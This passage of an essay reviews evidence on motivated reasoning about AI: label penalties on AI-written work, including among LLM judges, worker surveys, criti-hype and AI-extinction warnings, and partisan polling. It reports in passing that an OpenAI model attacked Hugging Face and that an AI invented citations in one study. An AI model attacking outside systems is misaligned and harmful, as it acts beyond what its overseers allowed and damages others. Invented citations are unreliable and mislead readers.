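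To find the source of the penalty, Raj and colleagues also asked participants how they saw the writing and its author. Participants considered the same text less authentic when they thought AI was involved, and this statistically accounted for the lower ratings in every experiment that measured authenticity. In two experiments, the researchers also measured whether participants felt that AI threatened their identity, but that feeling did not account for the penalty.

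That is the most direct evidence that a threatened sense of self doesn't explain the penalty, but people may not notice that they feel threatened, or may not want to admit it. And someone who already dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason, so the statistics cannot prove that the judgment about authenticity came first.

Another experiment in the series had some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. The article should have reduced the penalty if it came from doubts about AI's ability, and increased it if it came from a threat to human uniqueness. The penalty did not change detectably. Both explanations may be wrong, the two effects may have cancelled out, or one article may have been too little to matter.

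Perceived effort seems to play a part as well. In one experiment in *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues showed AI-made pictures to 60 Chinese students who were not studying art. The pictures were attributed to human artists, an ordinary AI or "SuperPainter", an invented system that supposedly took four years and 500 million yuan to develop and 30 to 40 minutes to produce a picture. The students thought that humans had put in the most effort, then SuperPainter, then the ordinary AI, and their ratings of creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy followed the same order. However, the students could reasonably expect an expensive new system to paint better than an ordinary one, so they may have been responding to its presumed quality as well as its effort.

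*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence that looks most like a defence of human uniqueness. In four experiments with 1,708 people, participants found the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. The difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that marking down AI art appears to protect the view that creativity belongs to humans.

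But anyone who believes, for whatever reason, that only humans can be creative will expect a machine's picture to lack creativity. If someone defines creativity as requiring a human maker, a lower rating for AI art follows from the definition. PsyPost notes that the experiments did not explain why people with this belief rated AI art lower. It would be a better sign of motivated reasoning if they also misjudged something unrelated to the belief, such as how accurately the artist had drawn a hand.

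Prior opinions also affect judgements of reasoning. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked people to rate the logic of two unlabelled texts, one by a person and one by AI. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was which, and their ratings matched what they already thought of AI's reasoning. Some errors favoured AI, as when some people who preferred its text praised it for citing research, although the AI had made up the citations.

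The results of Zhu and colleagues' experiments are harder to explain by the value people place on authorship, because workers choosing the more readable paragraph had little reason to consider who deserved credit for it. Zhu and colleagues suspect "human ego", though they say that this needs testing. They think it unlikely that raters were worried about AI making things up, because rephrasing and summarising leave little room for invention and they found no invented facts in the outputs they checked. Raters could still have expected invented facts, but that should hardly have affected their judgments of readability, since a false paragraph can be easy to read. So these raters probably did misjudge the quality of the text. Ego could be the reason, but so could a habit of assuming that people write better than machines, combined with a wish to finish quickly.

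### Evaluators with no human identity to protect

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, all 13 AI models favoured the human label. Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as it changed people's. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by the same 14 models against Queneau's, and the labels changed their choices by 25.8 points.

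These models have no human identity to protect, and if they took sides, one would expect them to favour AI. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models instead learned an association. Phrases such as "AI-generated" often appear near criticism in training text, and developers also train models to give answers that people approve of. Such a label could therefore make a model more likely to give a negative judgement.

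People could acquire the same association in much the way the models did. Someone who has read a hundred complaints about dull AI writing may start an AI-written essay expecting to be bored, even if they have no feelings about human uniqueness. The label penalty alone is therefore weak evidence of a threatened sense of self. But the models learned from human writers, some of whom may have complained about AI because they felt threatened. The models' bias shows that a learned association can be enough to produce the penalty, but not how much of the human penalty it explains.

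The reasons the models gave for their choices also changed with the labels. In an exercise that retold the bus story as science fiction, one model praised the invented alien vocabulary in Queneau's version when the labels were correct, but criticised the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped. The models changed their choice in 32.5 per cent of 5,846 such pairs of judgements. Haverals and Martin caution that the models gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not reveal how they chose.

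A human critic who applied this double standard would look like a clear case of motivated reasoning, since Kunda's theory predicts this kind of one-sided search for reasons. Yet here the double standard appeared without any apparent wish to reach a particular conclusion. A critic of AI who applies a double standard is biased, but may have picked up the bias from other people's writing without a personal reason to want AI to fail.

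People and the models responded differently to one exercise, a lipogram that had to avoid the letter *e*. Queneau's translator obeyed the rule, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 28.9 per cent of the time under its own name and 63.9 per cent under a human's. Among people, the share choosing it fell from 38.7 per cent to 18.2 per cent. With only about thirty people in each condition, that fall may be chance, but there was no sign that a human name made people overlook the broken rule. This would fit Kunda's view that bias needs a plausible justification. Most literary judgements offer no such check, because nobody can look up the correct rating for a poem. Even doctors who discount an AI's warning, by contrast, can later compare it with the patient's diagnosis.

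### Adding a threat

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to showing that people deny AI's competence when it threatens them, because it varied the threat. The researchers randomly divided 120 students into two groups and asked them to help a company evaluate an AI painting system. One group read that the system would assist the company's artists and reduce their workload. The other read that the company might cut artists' jobs if the system did well. In each of 40 rounds, the students saw two pictures, one labelled as an employee's work and one as AI's. They chose which was more creative, more aesthetic and more delicate, and which they preferred.

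Both groups chose the pictures labeled as human-made more often, and the threatened group did so by a wider margin. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups began with different opinions of AI. The instructions don't seem to explain the result either. A company thinking of replacing its artists with an AI system presumably considers the system very good, which should have raised the students' opinion of it.

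The experiment has a serious flaw, however, because the students believed that their answers could lead to people losing their jobs. A student who thought the AI's picture was better might have chosen the employee's out of sympathy, without misjudging either picture. Sympathy would probably affect a stated preference most, and there is some support for this interpretation in the results. The gap between the groups was largest for which picture they preferred (1.26 standard deviations), and smaller for creativity (1.04), delicacy (0.90) and aesthetic value (0.48). The students were also reading about a threat to other people, whereas a working illustrator would have her own income and standing to think about.

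In a stronger test, researchers would tell both groups that their answers would not affect anyone's job, and would ask a question with a correct answer, such as how many of an article's main points a summary included. If people who had read about the threat undercounted the points in AI's summaries even when they were paid to be accurate, then sympathy and respect for human authorship would not explain the result well.

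Zhang and colleagues also found a limit to the penalty. They asked 102 students to rate the novelty and usefulness of ideas for using new scientific materials, such as preserving flowers in transparent resin. Labelling an idea as AI-generated made no significant difference to the ratings, and a further analysis gave weak to moderate evidence that there was no penalty. Like Santoro and Monin's participants, who did not downgrade logic, these students seemed to feel no need to reserve scientific thinking for humans. The penalty isn't confined to art, since it also applied to AI's news summaries. Still, on this evidence, the wish to keep humans special is a more plausible reason for dismissing AI's poems than for doubting its mathematical proofs.

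## Jobs, standing and money, among those who dismiss and those who warn

Most people who write about AI for the public write for a living, and AI can now do much of that work. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, professors and students at a Boston University research lab, argue that this has distorted the debate. They assume that executives such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman believe their own hype because they profit from it. They also make the less familiar claim that academics, writers and artists accept weak criticisms of the technology because AI threatens their work and status.

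Translators, copy-editors and illustrators are losing commissions, and professors have had to redesign courses because students hand in essays written by chatbots. Their standing also depends on skill with words or images, which will count for less if anyone can get the same results from a machine. Anger at technology companies adds to these motives for dismissing AI. People who face no such threat may dismiss it because their friends do. Kumar and colleagues think it is probably rational to adopt the views of people one respects, but also that opposing AI has become a way to signal moral seriousness and that dissenters risk a pile-on.

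The essay contains no survey or experiment showing that these motives have this effect. Kumar and colleagues mainly argue that popular criticisms of AI are bad enough to need explaining. By their figures, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year. They add that data centres had existed for decades, but environmental concern about them spiked only after people had come to dislike AI for other reasons. That timing is some evidence for their view, but concern could also have grown because data centres did. They take worries about future growth seriously.

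Their best example is the philosopher Richard Chappell's observation that intellectuals used to defend file-sharing, fan fiction and remixes against strict copyright, and now often want strict copyright against AI companies. If people change their standards when their interests change, that is better evidence of a motive than a bad argument is. But Disney and Metallica used to be the ones who wanted strict copyright, so someone who always sides with individuals against the rich and powerful would have favoured loose rules then and strict ones now. Also, the people who defended file-sharing may not be the same people who now complain about AI.

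People who try to avoid bias can still be wrong about AI. Kumar and colleagues write that language models on their own cannot do cutting-edge research, which is hard to reconcile with the open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026.

### Arguments for sale

People who want to believe something can get arguments for it from others. Kumar and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Dan Williams, whose paper *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) starts from Kunda's finding that people can reach a welcome conclusion only if they can justify it. Finding a justification takes effort, so when many people want the same conclusion, someone else can earn a reward by finding one for them. Williams calls the product a rationalization, meaning information that someone creates or selects to support a belief that people want to hold for reasons other than its truth.

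Some buyers pay money, for instance for a newspaper subscription, but many offer attention and admiration instead. Readers cannot judge an argument before reading it, so sellers compete by building a reputation for reliably supplying the kind their readers like. Neither side has to realise what it is doing. A columnist may sincerely believe what she writes and still have her audience because she holds those beliefs rather than others.

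There is little demand for obvious falsehoods because readers cannot use them to justify anything. Most rationalizations are therefore accurate but selective, like a defence lawyer's account of a case. Kumar and colleagues point to critics who often write about chatbots spreading disinformation but ignore the possibility that chatbots are more accurate than the sources people would otherwise use.

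Williams's evidence comes mostly from American political media. Newspapers with mainly Democratic readers give more space to Republican scandals, and those with mainly Republican readers give more space to Democratic ones. A newspaper's slant follows its readers' politics, not its owner's. Partisans will also pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which suggests that the slant doesn't only reflect people's trust in sources that agree with them. And when fact-checkers convince partisans that a claim favouring their party is false, their support for the party does not fall, which suggests that it never depended on the claim.

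The same check would work for AI. Suppose a reader says she opposes AI because chatbots waste water. She then learns that, by Kumar and colleagues' figures, producing one hamburger takes as much water as answering about 200,000 queries. If she accepts this and remains exactly as opposed, water was probably not her real reason. She may have had several other reasons, though, so a researcher would need to ask about them beforehand.

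Williams describes the paper as speculative, and it does not discuss AI. It implies that demand for rationalizations rises when events threaten a belief, so columns dismissing AI should multiply after each striking result. But curious readers also want expert comment at those moments, so it would be more revealing to see which commentators keep their readers. If readers wanted accuracy, a columnist who predicted in 2022 that AI was about to stall should since have lost readers to one who did not. Commentators also supply rationalizations to AI enthusiasts and to people who fear AI.

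### What a taxi driver knows about Uber

The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom Kumar and colleagues quote, compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers have an obvious reason to criticise Uber, but they also know more than most passengers about tiredness, insurance and what happens when a car breaks down at night. A professor who has marked essays for twenty years is well placed to notice that students have stopped thinking for themselves. Kumar and colleagues accept that intellectuals and artists are experts on the institutions that AI may be damaging, so their position could either sharpen or distort their judgement. Avoiding the genetic fallacy requires examining their arguments directly.

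Professional expertise covers only some questions about AI. A novelist can judge whether a machine's story is dull and can report what has happened to her income, but she has no special insight into whether AI can find security flaws in a bank's software. If her doubts come from expertise, she should be more confident about the story than about the software. If she dismisses both equally, her doubts have some other cause, which could be a motive or just old information. Kumar and colleagues note that many critics have experience only with models that are several years out of date.

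The theory also has a difficulty they do not discuss. People normally fear a competitor because they think it might succeed. An illustrator who was certain that AI pictures were worthless would have less to fear, though she might still expect publishers to use them because they are cheap. A threat to her livelihood clearly gives her a reason to condemn AI, but less clearly a reason to doubt that it works, since many people are alarmed by AI because they think it does.

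### Denial or alarm among workers

Surveys of workers can roughly test whether a threat to people's livelihoods makes them deny what AI can do. If it does, workers in the occupations most exposed to AI should be especially reluctant to say that AI could replace them.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 7,106 workers in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, supported by Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Forty per cent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. This matches evidence about which jobs AI can do best, so many of the more exposed workers seem to recognise their exposure. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the Indian sample was mostly educated office workers and was unusually concerned about automation.

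Jacobs also classified people by what they valued most about work. Those who cared most about status and recognition were more concerned about losing their own jobs to AI than those who worked mainly for pay. If threatened status led to denial, one would expect them to be less concerned. But status-driven workers made up 27 per cent of the classified Indian sample and about 10 per cent of the British and American ones, so differences between countries may explain part of this result as well.

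The Canadian evidence is more ambiguous. *Tilting at the Machine?*, presented at a sociology convention in August 2026, draws on surveys of several thousand workers between 2022 and 2025. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more aware that automation was relevant to their work but did not feel more threatened. How threatened they felt depended on whether their job gave them resources that build a sense of control. In written answers from 1,960 workers, those at every level of the occupational hierarchy defended themselves with the same claims about what humans have and machines lack. Workers with a strong sense of control found these claims far more reassuring than others did.

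The exposed workers know that AI matters to their work, yet feel no more threatened than anyone else. They could be in denial, but exposure to AI doesn't necessarily put their jobs in danger. A lawyer who controls her own work, for example, may be able to hand the dull parts to AI and keep her job. Wishful thinking also doesn't explain why the least secure workers, who most need comfort, took the least from the same arguments. Perhaps they could not make those arguments convincing enough to believe, as Kunda's theory would allow.

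These findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Jacobs, who asked how likely replacement was and compared broad classes of worker. The Canadian study compared occupations and measured how threatened people felt. A manager may think AI will probably take over her job in eight years but not feel threatened, because she will retire in five.

A third survey, of over 1,500 American workers, compared people who use AI with people who do not. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy organisation, reports that non-users were 31 percentage points more likely to consider AI a threat to jobs in general and 18 points more likely to consider it a threat to their own careers. EIG suggests that using AI makes its limits more obvious, or shows people how it can help them.

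But people who fear AI may also avoid using it. Users may have a motive of their own, since someone who relies on a tool every day would prefer not to think it will put others out of work. The survey asked about earnings in 2024, so it probably predates the systems of late 2026, whose limits are harder to notice. Concern about AI was also part of a wider pessimism. People who thought good jobs were hard to find, or who were dissatisfied with their careers, were more likely to see AI as a threat.

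On balance, these results fit alarm at least as well as denial. White-collar workers are more likely than manual workers to expect replacement, and non-users are more likely than users to expect damage to jobs. A non-user who wanted to deny AI's power would be more likely to say that AI is overrated and will change little.

Alarm can be motivated too. A person who is angry about AI may readily accept any bad news about it, including news that it is powerful. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory, which is mainly about a wish to condemn AI, because people can condemn it as effectively by saying "it will take our jobs" as by saying "it doesn't work". Someone can believe both if they expect employers to replace good workers with software that does the job badly.

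None of the surveys asked workers a question about AI's abilities that had a correct answer. Researchers could describe twenty routine legal tasks to paralegals, ask how many a current AI system would do correctly, and then run the system on those tasks. If practising paralegals guessed too low and recently retired ones did not, the threat to livelihoods would be a plausible reason for the difference.

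### People who profit from reassurance

Threats to income can also affect people who own or run AI businesses. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports his accusation that AI leaders who warn of one have hidden motives. That month he also called predictions that AI would end the world by 2030 unscientific and urged governments to rely on existing laws instead of new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

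Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it could lose a great deal if governments restricted AI development. Its chief executive would have a reason to call the risk negligible whether or not it was, so the statement is weak evidence. Putting the probability of extinction by 2030 at exactly zero is also hard to defend. Many people who worry about AI think extinction by then is very unlikely, but nobody has evidence that could rule it out completely.

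Investors have also put money into politics. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that Leading the Future, an American political fund, had launched with $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future and a rival network spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primary elections. Of this, $21.3 million was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency funds spent a total of $250 million, and that most of the money they spent in competitive races backed losing candidates.

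Spending on this scale shows that some investors expect regulation to cost them a lot, but it doesn't show what they believe about the danger. A donor would give the same amount whether he had judged the risk fairly and found it small, had talked himself into that view, or didn't care. Only the second of these is motivated reasoning.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think AI companies profit from alarm. They often use the word "criti-hype", which the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). Vinsel defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". That could describe an independent critic with nothing to sell who accepts a company's boasts about its product and deplores the consequences. The word has since come to describe sellers too. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of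 a technology.

The charge became prominent in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed, and put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

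Coxon had added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because a technology that could end civilisation also sounds able to do ordinary work such as answering office emails. Marx (2026) likewise argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI attract press coverage and impress investors.

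Financial analysts give this some support. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), an analyst at S&P says that investors do not ask about the end of civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks that the danger may even help the companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Singh adds that a company wants this kind of attention before selling shares. These are informed opinions about investors, not measurements of how the warnings affected any company's value.

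Other investors see a risk for the companies. Peck also quotes Paul Kedrosky as saying that some fear the talk of doom could prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute their own. Mark Malek, an investment manager, worries less about extinction than about security failures that cost money. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) is a Chinese account of a discussion among editors of the news site TechCrunch. One editor says that recent incidents, such as an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, did not look like carefully packaged publicity and gave the impression that the companies were not fully in control of their products.

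The timing of the warnings also counts against the idea that companies invented them to sell shares. Richard Seymour makes the criti-hype charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he notes that fear of AI was already part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Marcus calls the extinction forecast absurd but still treats Coxon as a useful witness to what people inside the companies think. Coxon also gave up a job to speak out, which a publicity campaign would not normally require.

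Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. Their themes included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. When companies advertise to customers, they apparently prefer to promise help with work, though they may tell investors something different.

The accusation against Huang is hard to reconcile with the criti-hype charge. If talk of extinction increases spending on AI, the head of a company that sells AI chips ought to welcome it. A critic who accuses both Huang and Anthropic of talking up their own business has to explain why the same interest leads them to say opposite things. Regulation might explain the difference. Jones suspects that some AI companies want it because it would raise their rivals' costs, whereas Nvidia sells to many AI companies and may prefer as few restrictions as possible. But the critic should choose an explanation before hearing what an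 executive says.

It is plausible that an AI company loses little by calling AI dangerous and gains some prestige, whereas tobacco companies lost customers when people learned that smoking was deadly. AI executives would then have less reason to suppress such fears, and listeners would have a reason to look for supporting evidence beyond the executives' word. The stronger charge, that companies made up the danger to sell products, does not fit the evidence well.

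### Importance, loyalty and careers

People can benefit from warning about AI even if they have nothing to sell. A young mathematician, for example, might have a pleasant, well-paid job that makes little difference to anyone. If AI may destroy humanity and few people are working to prevent it, she could help save everyone by joining them. Although the danger is dreadful, that role is flattering, which gives her a motive to find the argument convincing and to stop looking for flaws once she does.

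Loyalty could also keep someone who works on AI risk convinced that the risk is serious. Many people in the field belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, or to communities close to it. A member may find friends, a partner and an employer there. If she decides that the risk is tiny, she may have to tell her friends that they have wasted years and her employer that her job should not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe similar pressure among AI's critics, who risk a pile-on if they disagree with their own side.

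A researcher whose salary comes from donors worried about extinction has a reason to keep thinking it likely. Seymour describes a common justification for building AI, which is that careless people will build dangerous systems if conscientious people do not. Anyone who relies on this justification needs the danger to be large enough for conscientiousness to matter, but not so large that taking part is indefensible. They therefore have a motive to favour a moderately high estimate, which is roughly what Hubinger gave. An honest assessment could produce the same number, so one cannot tell from the number alone whether the estimate was motivated.

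Warning about AI can also draw personal attacks. Marcus reports that opponents spread false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and, without real evidence, portrayed him as a Democratic operative. People who raised the danger when AI could barely hold a conversation had little hope of money or fame from it, so career incentives explain their belief less well than they explain the belief of someone who joined the field once it paid well.

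The tests for people who dismiss AI apply here too, including whether a person holds welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard. Statements against interest again deserve extra weight. A safety researcher would be making one if she announced that the danger had fallen and that her own funding should go elsewhere, as would Nvidia's chief executive if he called for limits on chip sales because AI had become too dangerous.

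### Who bothers to write

Motives also determine who joins the argument. Someone who thinks a bridge in her town is about to collapse will write to the council every week, but a neighbour who thinks it is safe will not write to say so. A councillor who counted the letters would conclude that the town thought the bridge was dangerous, even if nearly everyone thought it was safe.

The debate over extinction by AI has the same imbalance on a larger scale. Suppose 1,000 well-informed people study the arguments and 100 are persuaded. If 30 per cent of the persuaded and 1 per cent of the unpersuaded write about it, 30 authors will believe in the danger and 9 will not. More than three quarters of the authors will hold a view that nine tenths of the people who studied the arguments rejected.

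The imbalance affects quality as well as quantity. People who believe that everyone may die have good reason to spend years refining their case and preparing answers to common objections, and to set up organisations that pay others to do the same. Most people who find a flaw in the argument will return to their own work, because correcting it doesn't seem important to them. The doubters who do write usually need another reason, such as dislike of the people giving the warnings, political hostility, money or the fun of mocking a strange idea. Criticism written for these reasons can be good, but it is more often hasty or hostile.

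A newcomer who compares the two sides may therefore find the warnings more careful than the dismissals. She should expect much of this contrast whether or not the danger is real, so it is weak evidence about which side is right. It is also weaker evidence than it seems about why people doubt the danger. A critic may publish an article out of hostility but doubt the danger because of an ordinary judgement, one shared by thousands of people who never write about it.

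The silent doubters do not necessarily have better arguments. Some never looked closely, and the woman who writes about the bridge may be the only person who has inspected it. The imbalance has also shrunk now that proposals to restrict AI threaten profits. Leading the Future can pay for calm, professional arguments against regulation, though readers have to allow for its donors' interests.

With claims about capability, the imbalance may favour dismissal. Journalists, academics and novelists supply much of the published opinion about AI, and they are among the people whose work it threatens. Warehouse workers who are impressed by AI and engineers who use it all day seldom write essays about it. If Kumar and colleagues are even partly right, published opinion will be more dismissive of AI than the views of people who know it equally well but do not write. One remedy for both risk and capability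 claims is to choose qualified people without regard to their views, pay them to study the evidence, and publish whatever they conclude.

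## Political and group identity

Most people neither sell AI nor lose work to it, but nearly everyone cares what their friends and neighbours think of them. In 2012, Dan Kahan illustrated identity-protective cognition with the example of a barber in a rural South Carolina town. If the barber asked customers to sign a petition for action on climate change, Kahan wrote, he would soon be out of a job. The barber's vote and emissions are too small to noticeably affect the climate, so being wrong about it does him almost no harm, but disagreeing with his customers could put him out of business.

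The barber could privately accept the science and keep quiet, but pretending for years would be tiring, so it is easier to sincerely share the town's view. Kahan considers this reasonable for each individual but disastrous for everyone together, because a country full of people who reason this way will do nothing about climate change.

Beliefs about AI can work the same way, both for critics who risk being attacked by their peers for disagreeing and for effective altruists whose friends expect AI to cause human extinction. The theory explains why members of a group agree, but the group may still be right.

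It also applies only to beliefs that reveal which side someone is on. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure infections, so people do not lose friends over their answer. Surveys can help show whether AI has become a partisan subject.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people act by completing familiar patterns, in effect asking what "a person such as I" does in a given situation. On this view, the barber scoffs at climate warnings because that is what people like him do, without thinking about losing customers. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour but think their theory explains those effects more simply. If they are right, some apparent motivated reasoning involves no wish for a particular conclusion.

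### Does skill at reasoning make it worse?

Kahan suspected that people who reason well are more biased than others, because they can find better arguments for their group's position. In a 2012 survey of 1,540 American adults, he and his colleagues found that people with opposing cultural values disagreed more about the danger of climate change if they knew more science and were better with numbers.

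In an experiment circulated in 2013 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues then tested the numerical ability of 1,111 American adults and gave them a problem about a skin cream. One version of the problem gave these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Of the 298 users, 223 improved, or 75 per cent, compared with 107 of the 128 non-users, or 84 per cent. The cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number. Most participants got the problem wrong, though those who were good with numbers were more likely to get it right.

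Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down. The researchers could make the correct answer favour either side of the gun debate by swapping the column headings.

Participants were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage averaged 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and 45 points among those who were good with them, though the 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points. The advantage was probably larger for skilled participants because they stopped at their first impression if they liked it and did the arithmetic if they did not.

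That need not involve a motive. Tappin and colleagues' objection to similar designs applies here too, because a surprising table deserves a closer check and people who are better with numbers are also better at checking.

Later studies have mostly failed to find that politics biases people's reasoning more when they have better numerical skills. In 2017 Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that politics biased people's answers, but no more so among people who were better with numbers. Kahan and Peters replied the same year with a new study that did find the effect. A team led by Paul Connor tested 746 western Europeans on a version about immigration. Participants' answers leaned towards their politics, but their disagreement did not grow with numerical skill. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated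 reasoning in a large US probability sample.

The evidence for the basic bias therefore looks fairly solid, but the claim that skill makes it worse seems doubtful. That leaves little basis for assuming that a professor who dismisses AI is more or less biased than a plumber who does.

### Disliking the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) proposed a different reason for political disagreement about facts, *solution aversion*. People may deny a problem because they dislike its usual remedy. In one experiment, participants read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures together with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend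 on the policy.

Liberals showed the same tendency. Those who strongly favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

These shifts may be less irrational than they look. A carbon tax has no bearing on how fast the planet is warming, but the proposed remedy may be evidence about the source. A Republican who reads a forecast beside a call for new taxes may suspect that the forecaster wanted the taxes before making the forecast.

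Suppose researchers describe the same risk of losing control of AI systems to everyone, then propose government licensing to some people and private safety research to others. The theory predicts that opponents of regulation will rate the risk lower when they read about licensing. People who distrust large companies might rate it lower if the remedy were to let the biggest AI companies coordinate their plans without fear of antitrust law. If the remedy changes someone's estimate, and not by making them suspect the source, their dislike of the policy has affected their judgement of fact.

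A Politico poll from September 2026 suggests that many Americans can judge whether AI is dangerous separately from whether to slow its development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters particularly wanted to keep the American lead. If half of all respondents opposed slowing down, at least 13 per cent must have opposed it while accepting the danger. Solution aversion may still have affected some of the 37 per cent who did not report seeing the danger.

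### Newton's two camps

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. The first, which included Newton, thinks that "AI is real and dangerous" and will transform life for better and worse. The second thinks that "AI is fake and it sucks". Newton thought the second camp focused so much on AI's current faults that it missed how quickly the technology was improving, and blamed Gary Marcus for inspiring that camp.

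Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that hardly any prominent sceptic thinks AI is fake. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet doubted that larger language models would be enough for human-level intelligence, but many of them expected other methods to reach it. Critics of AI in schools worried that students would use it to avoid thinking, and they would have had no reason to worry if it were fake. Marcus accused Newton of distorting his position. Marcus had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and had asked a US Senate committee to regulate AI, which would be odd if he thought it was a sham.

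Newton's scheme also ties a claim about capability to a claim about risk, so it leaves out both the company director who expects AI to be powerful but safe and the nurse who fears AI because it is stupid. But people did repeat the "fake" view, and progress since 2024 has supported Newton's complaint about that view much more than it has supported the doubts of many people on Riley's list.

Though Riley rejects the idea of a single camp, he calls AI scepticism a movement, counts himself as a member and sorts the others into "wings". So people who disagree about what AI can do may still see themselves as on the same side. If that identity were distorting their judgement, they would be less critical of bad arguments from fellow members. One could check how often sceptics publicly correct other sceptics who say that AI only copies its training data, and how often AI safety researchers correct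 exaggerated warnings.

### How far views follow party

From 2021, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but the gap has since closed. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said this, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* adds that the parties still differed over regulation.

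Whether a poll finds a partisan gap now depends heavily on the question. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers asked whether AI was at least somewhat risky for society and found almost no difference between the parties. The parties differ more when pollsters ask about serious risks or the speed of development. Relevant surveys include YouGov's from early summer (YouGov, 2026), July (YouGov, 2026) and September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, YouGov, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes another, conducted in late September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

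| View (2026 surveys) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | 85% | 84% |
| AI is advancing too quickly, May–June (YouGov) | 71% | 66% |
| AI is advancing too quickly, July (YouGov) | 68% | 56% |
| AI's risks are very serious, 18–21 September (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast, 24–28 September (Ortutay and Sanders) | about 75% | about 50% |

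Democrats and Republicans agree on much of what should be done about AI. Most in each party told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent did not. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, at most 30 per cent of Republicans opposed this, even if every opponent was a Republican.

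Americans also disagree about which party handles AI better, but a poll's answer options can make them look more partisan than they are. In an April survey by Fox News (2026), voters chose the Democrats over the Republicans by 51 to 46 per cent, and 84 per cent of Republicans picked their own party. In a poll a few weeks earlier, reported by The Washington Times (2026), respondents could also say that both parties were inadequate or much the same, and only 20 per cent chose the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats. AP-NORC found that about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped, and roughly three in ten thought neither was.

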